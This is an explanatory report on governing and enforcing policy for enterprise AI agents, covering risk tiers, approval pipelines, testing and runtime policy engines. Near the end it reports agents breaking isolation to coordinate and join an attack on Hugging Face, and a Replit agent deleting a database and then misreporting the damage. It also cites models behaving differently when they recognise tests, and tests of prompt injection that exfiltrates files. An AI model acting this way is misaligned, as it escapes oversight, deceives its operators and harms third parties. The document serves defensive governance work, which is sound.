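Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work, also based autonomy on risk when it wrote rules for the agent that handles its own IT requests. In the case study it gave IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets, access requests and status enquiries, which make up 60% of requests, went into the lowest tier. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who made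 the request confirms it or objects, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, need more diagnosis. The agent investigates these and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releasing software into live use.

Dayos assigns tiers to requests rather than to whole agents, so one agent can have a different autonomy level for each kind of work. This is more precise than the retailer's table, but it makes the request labels very important. Dayos places "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, yet giving someone access usually means modifying their permissions. Its claim that everything in the lowest tier is reversible is also doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can reset it again but can't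 recover the files the impostor copied in the meantime. The tiers are still a good model for how to write rules. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so its results don't show that these particular rules are safe.

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, defined five levels of agency to determine how much review an agent needs. The levels depend on factors such as the agent's permissions, its data and the human oversight it gets. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through MSD's established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to specialists in the company's IT architecture. MSD is also building software to enforce policy while agents run, and wants it in place before allowing the higher levels of autonomy. It has a simpler rule for agents that come inside suppliers' products, which by default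 may act only within that supplier's own systems. Anyone can check whether an agent complies with this rule, and an employee who wants an exception has to justify it.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 add

Two widely known frameworks cover how an organisation manages its AI policies, but leave the organisation to set limits for particular agents. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function applies across the other three, and its first item expects policies to be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". A council that publishes a good policy but approves agents by instinct would not meet the last of these requirements. The accompanying *AI RMF Playbook* offers voluntary suggestions and is explicitly not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework. *NIST Launches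 AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems* (Werner, 2026) describes a separate initiative on standards for agents, which NIST announced in February 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can seek certification under it. It requires a documented policy for developing or using AI, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. The Cloud Security Alliance says the organisation must also compare its chosen safeguards with a list in the standard's Annex A, to check that it hasn't left out any it needs. Hyperproof, another software vendor, says the organisation then records which items on the list apply, which don't, and why, in a "statement of applicability".

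Those written reasons may be the most useful thing the retailer could borrow. If the council decides that the refund agent needs no independent security test and records why, an auditor can examine the reason and dispute it. Without a record, the auditor can't tell whether the council decided against the test or overlooked it. But a certificate would not show that $100 is a sensible limit.

### Precise rules and broad standards

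Lawyers call the $100 limit a rule. They call "Significant payments need a person's consent" a standard, because someone has to judge whether each payment is significant.

With a rule, developers know before they start what the agent may do, and software can check each refund. A persuasive department head can't talk a supervisor into treating a $100 limit as $300. But the rule also holds up low-risk cases, such as a $104 refund for an item the warehouse has already scanned back in, until a supervisor reviews them. More seriously, rules miss cases that nobody thought of. If the retailer later lets the agent extend subscriptions free of charge, the agent could give away $200 of service without making a "refund". A team in a hurry might even choose this form of compensation to avoid the limit. Each new definition closes one gap, but it also shows a determined team what the rule still doesn't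 cover.

A standard would cover the free subscription and would be harder to evade by changing a name, but people would be less certain how it applies. One supervisor may think $80 significant and another $500, and a team may spend three months building an agent before it learns what the council thinks. Software also can't apply the word "significant" directly, so someone must define it as a number or have another model make the judgement. IMDA accepts that a model can be the most effective safeguard where fixed rules can't define the risk, as with harmful content, which takes many forms. But for higher-risk actions, it suggests fixed controls built into the system.

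The choice between a rule and a standard should depend partly on how often a case arises. The refund agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, so writing one exact clause is worth an afternoon of the council's time. If the purchasing department proposes the company's first agent for negotiating with suppliers, the council has no experience to help it set a number. It would do better to apply a standard to that proposal, watch what happens and write a rule when a second such proposal arrives.

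Most policies will need both, and can combine them in several ways. For example, OMB lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, and an official who departs from the list must give written notice. This keeps common cases predictable and makes the person who wants an exception explain it. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, does something similar with its coding assistant, according to another of IMDA's case studies. A programmer can approve a pattern of commands in advance, but the assistant must get fresh approval for any command that fits the pattern but looks suspicious.

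The retailer could add a statement of purpose to its refund clause:

> This limit exists so that a person sees any large transfer of value to a customer before it happens. If an action not covered above would defeat that purpose, the agent must not take it until the council has decided.

That covers free subscriptions without defining them. It also brings back some uncertainty, since teams may disagree about what would defeat the purpose, but only in unusual cases. They still decide ordinary refunds by the number.

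### Precedents and dated revisions

Recorded decisions make a standard more predictable. Suppose the marketing department asks whether 12,000 loyalty points, worth $120, count as a transfer of value. The council decides they do, because customers can spend them like money. It records the date, the facts, the clause it applied and its reason. When customer service later proposes free delivery for a year, its manager can compare the two cases and predict the council's decision.

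The reason for a decision matters more than the result, because a record such as "Loyalty points: approval needed" would not help anyone decide a case about free delivery. Precedents also carry a risk, because one poor decision can spread to every similar case. A decision based on an agent's good test results may also no longer hold after a change of model. The council could let precedents based on test results lapse at the next material change. It could also move sound precedents into the policy at each revision, so that newcomers don't have to read many old decisions to learn what a term such as "refund" means.

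Revisions need dates for a similar reason. NIST numbers major and minor versions of its framework separately and keeps a table that dates and describes each change. If the retailer lowers its automatic limit to $80 on 1 June, a $95 refund that the agent pays on its own is within the rules on 31 May but a breach on 2 June. An investigator can tell which limit applied only if the retailer has kept both versions. The policy should also set a deadline for agents already in use to meet new requirements, because a permanent exemption would leave the oldest agents under the weakest rules.

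A review date is useful even when nothing has gone wrong. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. A policy that relies on technical safeguards can hardly stay fixed while those safeguards change, though the proof concerns security and doesn't show how often a council should revise its policy.

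Old versions can also mislead the agents. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's documents. The company told IMDA that, early in development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when its files held several versions of the same document, some of them expired. Cyber Sierra added version numbers and expiry dates to the files so that the agent would use only current ones. The refund agent could make the same mistake with last year's returns policy, and a supervisor who had also missed the update would approve the result.

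## How does an agent get from proposal to release?

The retailer's policy puts the refund agent in its highest risk tier, so only the council can approve its release. Before the vote, customer service has to build a file that the council can decide from. After it, a pilot has to show how the agent treats real customers. At each stage, somebody produces a document and may find grounds to stop the agent:

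| Stage | Who acts | Document | What would stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The head of customer service | Inventory entry with owner, purpose, tools and data | No named owner, or a banned use |
| Sorting | Customer service proposes a tier; the council's staff confirm it | Tier record with reasons | Access that nobody can justify |
| Testing and impact assessment | The product team | Test report and impact assessment | A missed pass mark, or a serious harm with no safeguard |
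| Independent review | A risk specialist who did not work on the agent | Written review | Results the reviewer cannot reproduce |
| Decision | The council | Decision record with conditions | A vote against, or missing evidence |
| Limited pilot | Customer service runs it; the reviewer checks the figures | Pilot report | A breach of any stop condition |
| Wider release | The reviewer confirms the conditions; IT raises the limits | Release record naming the exact version | An unmet condition, or a version nobody tested |

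### From registration to review

Teams should register an agent before anyone builds it, while the plan is still easy to change. The council's staff may notice that marketing already has an agent sending vouchers to the same customers. They can also ask whether the job needs an agent that makes payments. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, along with dismissing staff. A retailer that took this advice would let the agent prepare refunds and have employees issue them. Customer service would need a reason to let the agent issue refunds itself, such as customers waiting three days for $20. Customer service then proposes a tier, which the council's staff check against the tools and data in the inventory entry.

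The product team should fix its pass marks before it runs any tests, or it may settle for whatever score the agent gets. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends setting such criteria and running complete workflows in conditions as close as possible to live use. Under the retailer's policy, the team tests the agent on 1,000 past cases. For each one, it replays the customer's messages and compares the agent's decision with the correct one, which isn't always what staff decided at the time. Even published tests contain wrong answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The team also tries to get round the agent's limits, for example by splitting a refund into smaller ones or hiding instructions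 in an attachment.

The impact assessment covers the people the agent affects. The retailer's tests will tend to focus on wrong payments, which cost the retailer money, but a wrong refusal harms a customer who may not know how to appeal. For high-impact AI, GSA requires an impact statement and a test plan, and the plan must show that people can contest the system's results. The retailer might check whether its agent refuses more often when a customer writes in poor English.

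The independent reviewer then repeats some of the tests with cases the team has never seen. Otherwise the team could adjust the agent's instructions until it passed the 1,000 known cases and learn little about how it would handle new ones. At GSA, the Chief AI Officer or a designee evaluates high-impact systems. This separates the evaluator from the builders, though federal Chief AI Officers must also promote AI.

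### An approval with conditions

The council could approve the agent, refuse it or send it back for more evidence. It could also approve a narrower use than customer service wanted. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for qualifying business agents, ties each qualification to a stated oversight policy, so an agent might qualify if staff check its work but not if it acts alone. The retailer's decision could read:

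> The council approves version 1.4 of the refund agent for a pilot and then for wider release, on the following conditions. For the first two weeks, the agent decides every case but pays nobody, and staff continue to issue refunds. For the next four weeks, it handles a random 5% of requests and may pay up to $100 per order without consent, and up to $3,250 a day in total. Staff check all its decisions. Customer service stops the pilot at once if the agent exceeds a limit or obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message. Wider release may begin if the agent gets no more than 7 of about 2,800 decisions wrong and the independent reviewer confirms the count. This approval lapses after 12 months or at any material change. The finance director has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

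For the first two weeks, the agent runs in shadow mode, working on real cases beside the existing process without its decisions taking effect. *The Integrator Advantage* considers this the most important practice in introducing an agent, because it exposes missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees have been making without telling anyone. Shadow mode can't show how customers react to the agent, since none of them deals with it. The next four weeks are a canary release, in which the agent does a small share of the work with real consequences. Its daily ceiling during the canary release is $3,250, which is 5% of the $65,000 that the policy allows in full use.

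The limit is set at seven errors so that an agent is unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose the council will tolerate one wrong decision in 200, about the rate of the retailer's own staff. An agent with exactly that rate would average 14 mistakes in 2,800 decisions and make seven or fewer only about 3% of the time. A count that low is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below one in 200. *READY or Not* similarly requires that results on cases kept out of an agent's development statistically support the target before the agent qualifies. The sample also has to be random, because supervisors who gave the agent only simple requests would learn nothing about how it handles hard ones.

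The decision authorises wider release in advance, so the council doesn't need a second hearing. But no council member looks at the pilot unless something goes wrong, which makes it important that the reviewer confirms the error count. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a sequence with independent review after the canary release and before wider use. The retailer's reviewer acts both before and after the pilot, which takes more time but ensures that somebody outside the team examines the agent before it pays any customer.

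The release process also needs a rule for mixed test results. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), each of three layers of testing ends in a decision to promote, hold or roll back. A release goes ahead only if all three layers end in promote, and a single rollback blocks it, so a good score in one layer can't offset a bad one in another. The retailer could use the same rule with a stricter threshold, because a layer with a 60% pass rate leads only to a hold, which is far too lenient for an agent that moves money.

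### What testing before release can show

If the payment system itself enforces the refund agent's $100 limit, a few test payments are enough to confirm it, because the limit doesn't depend on the model. The agent's judgement is harder to test, because the agent may handle a message correctly today and get the same message wrong tomorrow.

*AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose such variation, but stronger models vary too. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that all often failed to repeat a success.

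*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 60,000 runs of coding agents, in which an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one run of the test to another. Setting the model's randomness control to zero did not remove the variation. An agent can also be less reliable than its average score suggests. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt, but solved only 15.5% of them on all five attempts. The retailer should therefore run each of its 1,000 cases several times and report how many the agent gets right every time.

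An agent can also issue a correct refund without following the required procedure. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking and insurance. The required procedure might include giving the customer a legal notice. The agents reached the right result in 69% of the 840 runs, but they reached it and followed the procedure in only 14%. A language model did much of the grading, and it agreed with a human expert on 88% of the 120 runs they both judged. It passed slightly more of those runs than the expert did, so harsh grading is unlikely to explain the gap.

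A model can be a poor grader of other things, such as whether an agent made a forbidden change. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations and graded them in several ways. A language model that read the transcripts agreed with a check of the final database on only 56% of them. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had changed a record when the policy forbade any change, for example by cancelling a booking. The model passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what material it had to read, and a stronger model passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred.

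Eleven cases is a small sample, and Im's rule works only if the tester knows in advance whether a change is right. The rule would also miss a refund of the wrong amount. But the retailer knows the right answers for its past cases, so it can compare every payment with the correct figure and use a model only for things like tone. Checking payments matters because Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in their customer-service tests.

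Tests reveal less about kinds of failure that have never occurred. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop looking for them. A developer keeps running test sessions, and after each one the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. With records of real coding sessions, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring that limit below 10%. Using a model to label most of the sessions reduced the number that needed an accurate label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. The coding failures fell into 538 types, and a refund agent probably has fewer ways to fail. Even so, a 10% limit is weak assurance for an agent that decides 2,000 cases a day.

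The retailer's own tests have similar limits. If the agent made no mistakes in 1,000 representative cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or six wrong decisions a day. A flaw that affects one case in 10,000 would appear about once every five days in full use, but the pilot's 2,800 decisions would have only a one in four chance of including it. A pilot in autumn would also miss the January peak in false claims.

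OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will give bad replies after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies as the forecast. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, apparently because the test environment differed from the live one. The method avoids a weakness of ordinary tests, since models can recognise those tests and may behave differently as a result. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the ordinary tests as tests, but mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

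Agents are harder to test before release than chatbots because what they do depends on the state of other systems. If the retailer replays a March complaint in June, the order record may already show a refund. Connecting the untested agent to the live payment system would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools, with access to the files as they were at the time of the original task. For coding work inside OpenAI, this was realistic enough that another model could not reliably tell simulated runs from real ones. The retailer could restore a copy of its order database to the date of each complaint, but it still couldn't reproduce dishonest customers who change their stories once they discover that software is making the payments.

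### More cases than the council can hear

Suppose the retailer's council meets 26 times a year and decides six cases at each meeting, for a total of 156. If departments propose 400 agents a year, someone else must decide the other 244 (61%), or the backlog will grow each year by more than 18 months of council work. To hear all 400, the council would have to take 15 or 16 cases per meeting. In a three-hour meeting, that would cut the time for each case from 30 minutes to less than 12.

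Material changes also need decisions, which makes the shortage worse. The refund agent needs five decisions in its first year, including the initial approval, so the council's 156 decisions would cover only 31 agents like it.

Sorting by risk tier saves the most time. If 60 of the 400 proposals are in the top tier, the council can hear them all and have 96 decisions left for material changes, which is fewer than two per top-tier agent. But the council doesn't review the other 340, so if teams rate 5% of them too low, 17 agents that belong in the top tier will never reach it. Auditing a random tenth of the 340 would find about two of those 17.

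Someone still has to decide those 340 cases. A consultancy's article on Mondaq recommends delegating approval of low-risk systems and setting the criteria in advance, so that staff don't negotiate every case from scratch. Department heads would decide quickly, but they want the agents they are judging and may not see how those agents combine with others. A central team of specialists would decide more consistently but could develop its own queue.

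Pre-approved designs suit agents that differ only in detail. The council might approve one design for an agent that reads the product catalogue and drafts replies for staff to send. Any department could then register and use an agent of that design without adding tools or data. Fifty such agents would need only one council decision. But they would share any flaw the council had missed, and the retailer might have to retest all 50 at once if the model changed. Teams may also force an unusual project into an approved design to avoid a hearing.

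Using software to help prepare files shortens each case and leaves the decision with the council. Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* proposes a structured record for every agent, which the owner completes with the help of software. It considers a record good if reviewers can decide from it without going back to the owner. If better files cut each hearing from 30 minutes to 20, the council could decide 234 cases a year, still well short of 400. A well-written file can also make weak evidence look strong, and a team that no longer writes its own risk assessment may understand the risks less well.

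Deloitte goes well beyond preparation and wants "Risk Agents" to settle most cases themselves, passing only exceptional ones to people, who remain accountable for the results. That could clear the queue, but it would use agents to approve agents, and an error in a Risk Agent could affect hundreds of releases. Deloitte says each Risk Agent should first go through the same approval process as any other agent, but the firm, which sells consulting services, reports no error rates.

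In a company described in *The CASE Framework* (2026), automated release removed the approval bottleneck, but growth was then limited by how fast the company could build oversight for its agents. The retailer would probably do best to sort agents by tier, delegate decisions on the lower tiers, and use pre-approved designs for common tasks. It could automate the paperwork for the top tier too, but the council should keep those decisions because they are few enough to hear and involve the largest potential losses.

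### Bought-in agents and unannounced changes

A council can only decide cases that somebody brings to it, and a supplier may add AI to software that the organisation already has or is buying for another purpose. For example, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, describes how the agency GSA acquired software for tracking building maintenance and the supplier included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. In another case, the disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to meet its deadlines and then found that it could not require the supplier to test the AI after the award.

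The retailer usually can't inspect a supplier's model, but it can test the agent on its own past cases, which it should keep secret from the supplier. Under OMB's purchasing guidance, the data for an independent evaluation should be inaccessible to the supplier and as close as possible to the data in real use. A supplier's own test scores are a poor substitute, and NIST officials told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI don't yet exist.

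Suppliers may not know the effect of an update either. In a survey of 27 AI product companies, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating them, and 70% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task.

The contract is the best place to deal with this. The retailer could ask for 30 days' notice of any new model, the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and access to records of what the agent did. A small customer may not get these terms from a large supplier, but it can still limit the damage by keeping the payment limits in its own systems, so that an update to the supplier's agent can't raise them.

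To detect an unannounced update, the retailer could run the same 200 test cases every night. A drop of three points would be weak evidence of an update, because Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences of that size when the agent had not changed. Repeated runs would make a real drop easier to recognise. The retailer also needs to compare results by type of case, because an updated refund agent might get better at late parcels and worse at duplicate claims while its average score stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that changing the software around a model can alter which tasks it solves without improving its overall score.

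If the tests reveal a material change, the old approval no longer covers the agent. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) treats every promotion as reversible, and under its scheme a changed agent would return to shadow mode until it had passed the replay and canary stages again. With its own agent, the retailer could instead go back to the previous version, provided it had stored that version's instructions, tools and permissions with the model's version number. With a supplier's agent, the old model may no longer exist, so the retailer needs enough trained staff to issue refunds themselves.

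An urgent security fix can't wait for the council's next meeting. The retailer could adopt the exception that research ethics committees make for changes that remove an immediate hazard. It would install the fix at once and limit the agent to proposing refunds until the tests were complete.

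## How is the policy enforced after release?

After the council approves the refund agent for wider release, it might not review the agent again until the approval expires after 12 months. Until then, the written policy affects the agent's decisions only if software checks those decisions against it, or if someone notices a breach and has the power to stop the agent.

### An owner, an identity and limited permissions

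Enforcement starts with the inventory, because software can apply an agent's limits only if it can identify the agent. The consultancy Bain wants one central register of every agent in use, in pilot or in development. Each entry records the agent's owner, permissions, degree of autonomy, lifecycle stage and permitted models. The owner is accountable for the agent and is the person to contact when it misbehaves.

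The agent also needs its own account. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from Nudge Security, a security vendor, on agents that employees build inside office software. These agents often run on their creator's credentials, so the logs attribute their actions to the employee. If the refund agent used a supervisor's login, nobody could tell which of them had issued a $90 refund. The agent could also approve its own refunds above $100, because the payment system would treat the approval as the supervisor's.

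If an agent has its own account, IT can limit it to the tools and data listed in its release approval. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which whoever is responsible for a data source sets the most that any agent may do with it, and each agent's policy can only narrow those permissions. For example, customer service could stop its agent from reading home addresses, but could not give it access to the payroll.

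Software can check some rules before the agent starts work. Kaptein and colleagues propose refusing to run any agent that lacks a recorded owner, purpose or risk class. They also store a hash of the agent's definition, a short code that changes whenever the definition does. If someone adds a line to the refund agent's prompt, the new hash won't match the stored one, and the agent can't start until someone registers the new version. This check takes little effort and detects unreported changes, but a mismatch doesn't show whether someone corrected a spelling or added a rule about who gets paid. The check would also miss a supplier's update to the model if the definition contained only the model's name.

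### What happens when the agent requests a tool

Other rules depend on what the agent is trying to do, so software has to check them at that moment. This is runtime enforcement. For a refund it works like this:

1. The agent requests the refund tool, with an order number and an amount of $80.
2. Software between the agent and the payment system intercepts the request. The agent has no other route to the payment system.
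3. A policy engine, the program that applies the rules, gathers the facts it needs, such as the agent's identity and any earlier refunds on the order.
4. The engine compares the facts with the rules and returns one of three answers: allow, block or escalate.
5. If the answer is allow, the payment system pays. If it is block, the agent receives a refusal, usually with the reason. If it is escalate, the request waits for a person.
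6. The engine logs the request and the answer, and adds any refund paid to the total for that order.

If the agent had already paid $80 on the same order, the engine would escalate the request. The engine thus enforces the limit in the retailer's written clause, whatever the agent argues.

Policy as code means writing such rules in a form that software can apply. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* gives the example of Rego, a language for writing rules that Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine, can read. Systems use different names for the three answers. *Agentao* (2026) calls them allow, prompt and deny. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), an answer can also include duties, so the engine might allow a refund on condition that the finance department is notified.

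The designers must also decide what happens when rules conflict or the engine breaks down. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) let any rule that forbids an action override every rule that permits it. Kaptein and colleagues want agents to stop if the engine is unavailable, at least where regulators require a guarantee. For the retailer, an hour's outage would then delay about 80 decisions. Under Millstone and colleagues' design, an escalated request is refused if nobody answers it by its deadline. If a person consents, the held request is released unchanged.

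The checks take little time. In a test with 32 agents working at once, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median time of less than a millisecond per decision.

### Rules about a whole sequence of actions

To catch a harmful sequence of permitted steps, such as reading confidential data and then emailing an outsider, the engine has to consider what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues express this by defining a policy as a function:

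π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent and its registered details, P is the path (everything the agent has done so far in the task), s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. The function must give the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

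Ordinary access control is a special case of a policy that considers only the agent's identity and the type of action. An agent allowed to send email can therefore send it regardless of what it has read. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it makes some actions less likely without evaluating any of them.

Suppose the retailer lets another of its agents trace lost parcels. The agent needs to read customers' records, which are confidential, and to email courier companies. The retailer adds a rule that the agent may not email anyone outside the company once it has read a confidential record in the same task. The function then returns 1 if s\* is an external email and P contains a confidential record, and 0 otherwise:

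| Agent's request | Confidential record already read? | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the courier to ask where a parcel is | No | 0 | Allow |
| Read the customer's record | No | 0 | Allow, and note that the task now involves confidential data |
| Email a colleague in customer service | Yes | 0 | Allow |
| Email the courier again | Yes | 1 | Block |

Both emails go to the courier through the same tool, so checking each request alone would give the same result for both. The engine can distinguish them by storing just one fact about the task, without rereading the whole path.

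There are alternatives to blocking the email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) considers a similar case and proposes either withdrawing the agent's ability to send external messages as soon as it reads confidential content, or referring the message to the user. The system in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) ends the agent's session, which is safer if an attacker has taken control but loses any unfinished work.

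However, the retailer's rule is too broad, because it also stops the agent from writing to the customer whose record it has just read. A better rule, from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), allows a message only if every recipient may read all the data it draws on. The customer and the staff may read the customer's record, so the agent may send it to the customer but not to the courier. If the courier and the staff may read the delivery log, a message that draws on both documents can go only to the staff, who may read both. But it is hard to know what a message draws on. Once the model has read both documents, a cautious engine has to treat anything the model writes as if it may contain something from each.

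One agent's path isn't always enough to enforce the policy. If the refund agent pays a customer and the marketing agent sends the same customer a voucher, neither path contains both actions, so the engine can compare them only through the shared record Σ. The engine also has to update Σ quickly, or two agents acting in the same second could each find no record of the other's action.

An engine usually applies many policies to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into a single score:

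v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If three policies each return 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. An engine that blocks anything above 0.4 would stop this action, although each policy alone returned only half that. The combined score is the true probability of breaking at least one policy only if the policies fail independently, which is unlikely when several concern the same data. The inputs are also uncertain. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in the product they describe, from the company Kyvvu, are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with actual violations. Most useful policies avoid the problem because they return only 0 or 1, so breaking any one of them gives a combined score of 1.

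### What enforcement prevents, and what it costs

Several groups of researchers have tested enforcement systems. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent a document with hidden instructions to email top-secret files to an outsider. When the only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent the files in all five trials. When a rule blocked external email after the agent had read both untrusted and sensitive material, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless email task every time. Five trials with one small model are limited evidence, but rules also worked in a much larger test with another model, where a different set cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. Those rules also sharply reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

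Enforcement can also help an agent do its job. In simulated airline customer service, the same researchers' rules raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, averaged over three models. When the engine blocked an improper cancellation, for example, the agent received the reason and could correct itself.

Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda, compared written instructions with enforcement software in 3,621 trials that used imitation business software. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Agents with six data-handling rules in their prompts failed in 57.6% of trials, and adding the enforcement software cut that to 0.2%. On their own, the rules reduced exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but they did little to keep protected data from reaching the model, which happened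 in 52.1% of trials with the rules and 55.1% without them.

In the same trials, the share of requests that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. That drop overstates the loss, because 12 of the 71 tasks were requests the policy was supposed to refuse or hold. But even on tasks where the software was only meant to remove some of the data, agents finished just 71.7%. Only five tasks should have passed through untouched, which is too few to show how often enforcement would obstruct ordinary work. The retailer could find out by running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend.

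All of these systems depend on the agent being unable to bypass the policy engine, and an agent that can write and run its own code may find a way to do so. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called it reasonable but fragile to assume that current agents don't plan around their controls. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that makes the assumption look even weaker. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but decided to continue because other agents were doing it. The agents got past a separation that their operator was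 relying on, though it was not a policy engine. For a payment agent, the safest course is not to let it run code at all.

### Exact rules and judgements

Software can check a rule such as "no more than $100 per order" exactly, but a standard such as "don't promise a customer anything we can't deliver" needs a person or a model to judge each message. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) draw a similar distinction in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, which proposes a framework they have not yet tested in practice. A hard rule always sends payments above a threshold to a person. A soft rule applies to files saved outside the approved folders, and a language model helps to assess whether the action is acceptable.

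Exact rules still produce errors, but they produce the same error every time, so a tester can find and fix it. The usual cause is a wrong fact or a careless definition. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that blocked a legitimate booking because it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" and the database contained "London Luxury". If someone at the retailer forgets to label a file as confidential, even a correctly written rule will let the agent email it to anyone.

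A judgement can be wrong even when the facts are right. A person or a model may allow a harmful action, block a harmless one or treat two identical cases differently. In Millstone and colleagues' study, two models graded the same trials and disagreed in roughly one case in eight about whether the agent had fulfilled the request. A model can also follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging, which can't happen with a rule that compares two numbers.

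False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. Suppose the refund agent sends 2,000 messages a day and two of them make an improper promise. A model that catches 90% of such promises and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag about 22 messages a day, and only one in 12 would be a real violation. Someone has to read the other 20, or those customers get no answer.

A model can do well when the rules are clear and the facts are complete. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that a model and a set of exact logical rules each classified all 20 test cases correctly. But the researchers had developed the cases together with the rules, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model handles vague policies or missing information. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model more cautiously, only to extract facts about a request, such as where a payment detail came from, and applies fixed rules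 to make the decision.

Tiffany and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also limit what a model's judgement can do. In their system, a model may judge whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but its answer can't change who is allowed to receive the email. They tested the system assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool any model that read untrusted text. On long office tasks, the system ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without restrictions. Of the attacks that remained possible, 84% depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was supposed to write, so better exact rules would not have stopped them. The retailer should therefore put exact limits on anything that moves money or data, and use models'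 judgements only to restrict the agent further.

### Logs, incident reports and suspension

A log lets the retailer find out what happened when a rule failed or didn't exist. It should record each request, the facts the engine used, the version of the policy in force and the answer. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies issued guidance on agents. TechInformed reports that the agencies want operators to monitor tool calls, decisions and actions as well as inputs and outputs, and to log every change to an agent's identity or privileges. Such a log contains much of the data the policy is meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving auditors wide access to the decisions but restricting access to the content.

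The agent's reports on its own work may be untrue, so the retailer should compare them with the payment system's records. Bain cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database and incorrectly told the developer that nobody could reverse the deletion.

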